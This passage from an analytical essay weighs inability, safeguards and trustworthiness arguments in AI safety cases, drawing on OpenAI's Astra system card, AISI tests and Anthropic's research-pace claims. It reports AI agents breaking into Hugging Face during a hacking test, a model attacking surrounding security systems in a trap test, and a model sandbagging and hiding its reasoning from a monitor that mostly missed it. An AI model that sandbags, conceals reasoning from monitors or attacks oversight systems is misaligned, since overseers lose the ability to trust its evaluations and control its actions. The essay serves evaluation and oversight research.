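where both probabilities are for a single attempt. Suppose that 0.5% of an attacker's requests get through every layer and 10% lead the company to close the account. The attacker then has about a 4.8% chance of success with one account. With 20 accounts, the chance is about 62%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the safeguards argument needs a further premise, that banned attackers can't easily come back. This is an inability claim about people, and nothing in the model's test scores supports it.

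The AI Security Institute expected such developers to argue that their models are too weak to cause serious harm on their own initiative. OpenAI can't also argue this about Astra's hacking, because the finding that Astra is Critical means it can attack well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI relies instead on evidence about the model's behaviour.

This evidence followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then built a trap from the hardest tasks in that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never tried. This supports a trustworthiness argument, which faces all the difficulties that an inability argument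 avoids. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, partly by reading its written reasoning. This monitoring is only useful if the model can't hide what it is doing, which is another inability claim. OpenAI tested that claim by giving Astra difficult maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on software. The monitor that saw everything Astra did always detected this, and OpenAI concluded that the model probably can't do complex harmful reasoning without being detected.

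Other results in the same card are less reassuring. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Sol. AISI found that Astra had a time horizon of about 31 minutes on competition maths problems when it wrote out no reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, although AISI noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors.

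OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Astra hid its reasoning most successfully in tests where OpenAI had told it to. Still, the difficulty of detecting sandbagging also affects every claim in the card that Astra lacks some dangerous ability, because those claims rest on test scores.

### Where developers still claim inability

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but says it is not Critical. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI kept one of its three older tests and added three new ones that use unpublished data. All four require the model to predict the results of real experiments, and Astra's best score on each was on the safe side of the threshold. Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude Opus 5.5, but mostly by comparing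 it with an earlier model.

| Test | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell, used in gene therapy, will package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How bacterial viruses and their hosts will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These tests fit an inability argument fairly well. OpenAI thinks that reaching the Critical threshold requires getting past several bottlenecks, including the design of new pathogens. If each is necessary, a model that fails at one is below the threshold.

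How far the scores are from the thresholds matters less if the thresholds are in the wrong place. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and says they are difficult to set. For the three new tests, it used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's score on the gene therapy test is only 12% below the threshold, and AISI would have less confidence in a result that close. Astra scored almost the same as Sol on that test, so there is no sign that the gap is closing quickly.

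SecureBio also tested Astra and found that it was among the first models it had tested that could generate designable proteins within the limits of its design task. A version without safety training wrote the first answer to get full marks on a test of evading DNA screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be efficient or reliable in practice.

One of the retired tests shows that a low score can be misleading. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the model was not told this. Astra scored 0%, against a danger threshold of 30%. If the score is the share of tasks in which the model chose the right candidate, picking one at random would give 20%. A score so far below chance suggests that Astra was answering a different question from the one being scored, perhaps by choosing several candidates or none. OpenAI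 retired the test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that there was a single right answer.

OpenAI also says that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement, the category that covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic makes a related claim about its models, based on a different kind of evidence.

### Anthropic's pace of research

Anthropic reasons that if its models could greatly speed up AI research, its own research would have sped up, but the company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of that research. This argument rests more on records of Anthropic's own work than on tests that its models failed.

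This avoids several weaknesses of tests. It looks at real work, so it needs no proxy. Anthropic's staff use the models for months and have strong reason to get good results from them, so poor prompting is less of a concern than in a test. The method also still works when models reach the top of the available tests, and a record of completed work is less prone to error than the employee survey Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6.

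But a steady pace is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, since research depends on more than the tasks that AI can do. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time coding, and a model makes coding ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the work takes 64% of the original time and the overall pace rises by a factor of about 1.6. That is less than a doubling, even though the model is very good at coding. If coding had taken 60% of the time, the same model would have raised the pace by a factor of about 2.2. These bottlenecks might also be quite different at another company, or for somebody who stole the weights.

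The pace could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A company may speed up without help from its models if it hires many researchers or buys much more computing power, and a shortage of computing power may mask help that the models do give. Anthropic has to estimate what its pace would have been without the models, because no record of its work can show that directly.

Requiring the doubling to be "sustained" adds a delay. A company that waits six months to be sure its pace has doubled will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. It also can't have a sustained record for a model it has only just finished training. The decision to release a new model therefore depends on how earlier models affected the work and on what the company has seen during a shorter period of internal use.

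For these reasons the finding is closer to monitoring for harm than to the standard inability argument. Like the hacking template's answer to novel attacks, it can be a good argument if the acceleration would be gradual and Anthropic would slow down on seeing it. Outsiders cannot check either premise from a statement that the pace has not doubled. They would need to know at least how Anthropic measures pace, what baseline it uses, and how small an increase it could reliably detect.

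### Which argument is cheaper?

Safeguards are expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of Astra adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks, and expects its checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work to defend against hackers. A smaller company may not be able to afford such safeguards, so inability could well be the only argument it can make, at least while its models are well behind the most capable ones.

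For the largest companies, inability is starting to become harder to argue than the alternatives. Showing that Astra is below the Critical threshold in biology required unpublished experimental results from outside scientists, a survey of experts and versions of the model without safety training. A good inability argument also requires testing models with their safeguards off, which has itself become dangerous. OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which implies that they were not in force during the test. The agents ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so models below that threshold can still do harm.

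Once a company has built safeguards for one model, it can reuse much of them for the next, so treating every new model as dangerous may be cheaper than finding out whether it is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, summarises the company's approach as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, which are all ways to manage models that may be capable of harm. Relying on safeguards gives developers less reason to pay for studies that would show how capable their models are. A precautionary rating can then remain in place for years without anyone learning whether the danger was real.
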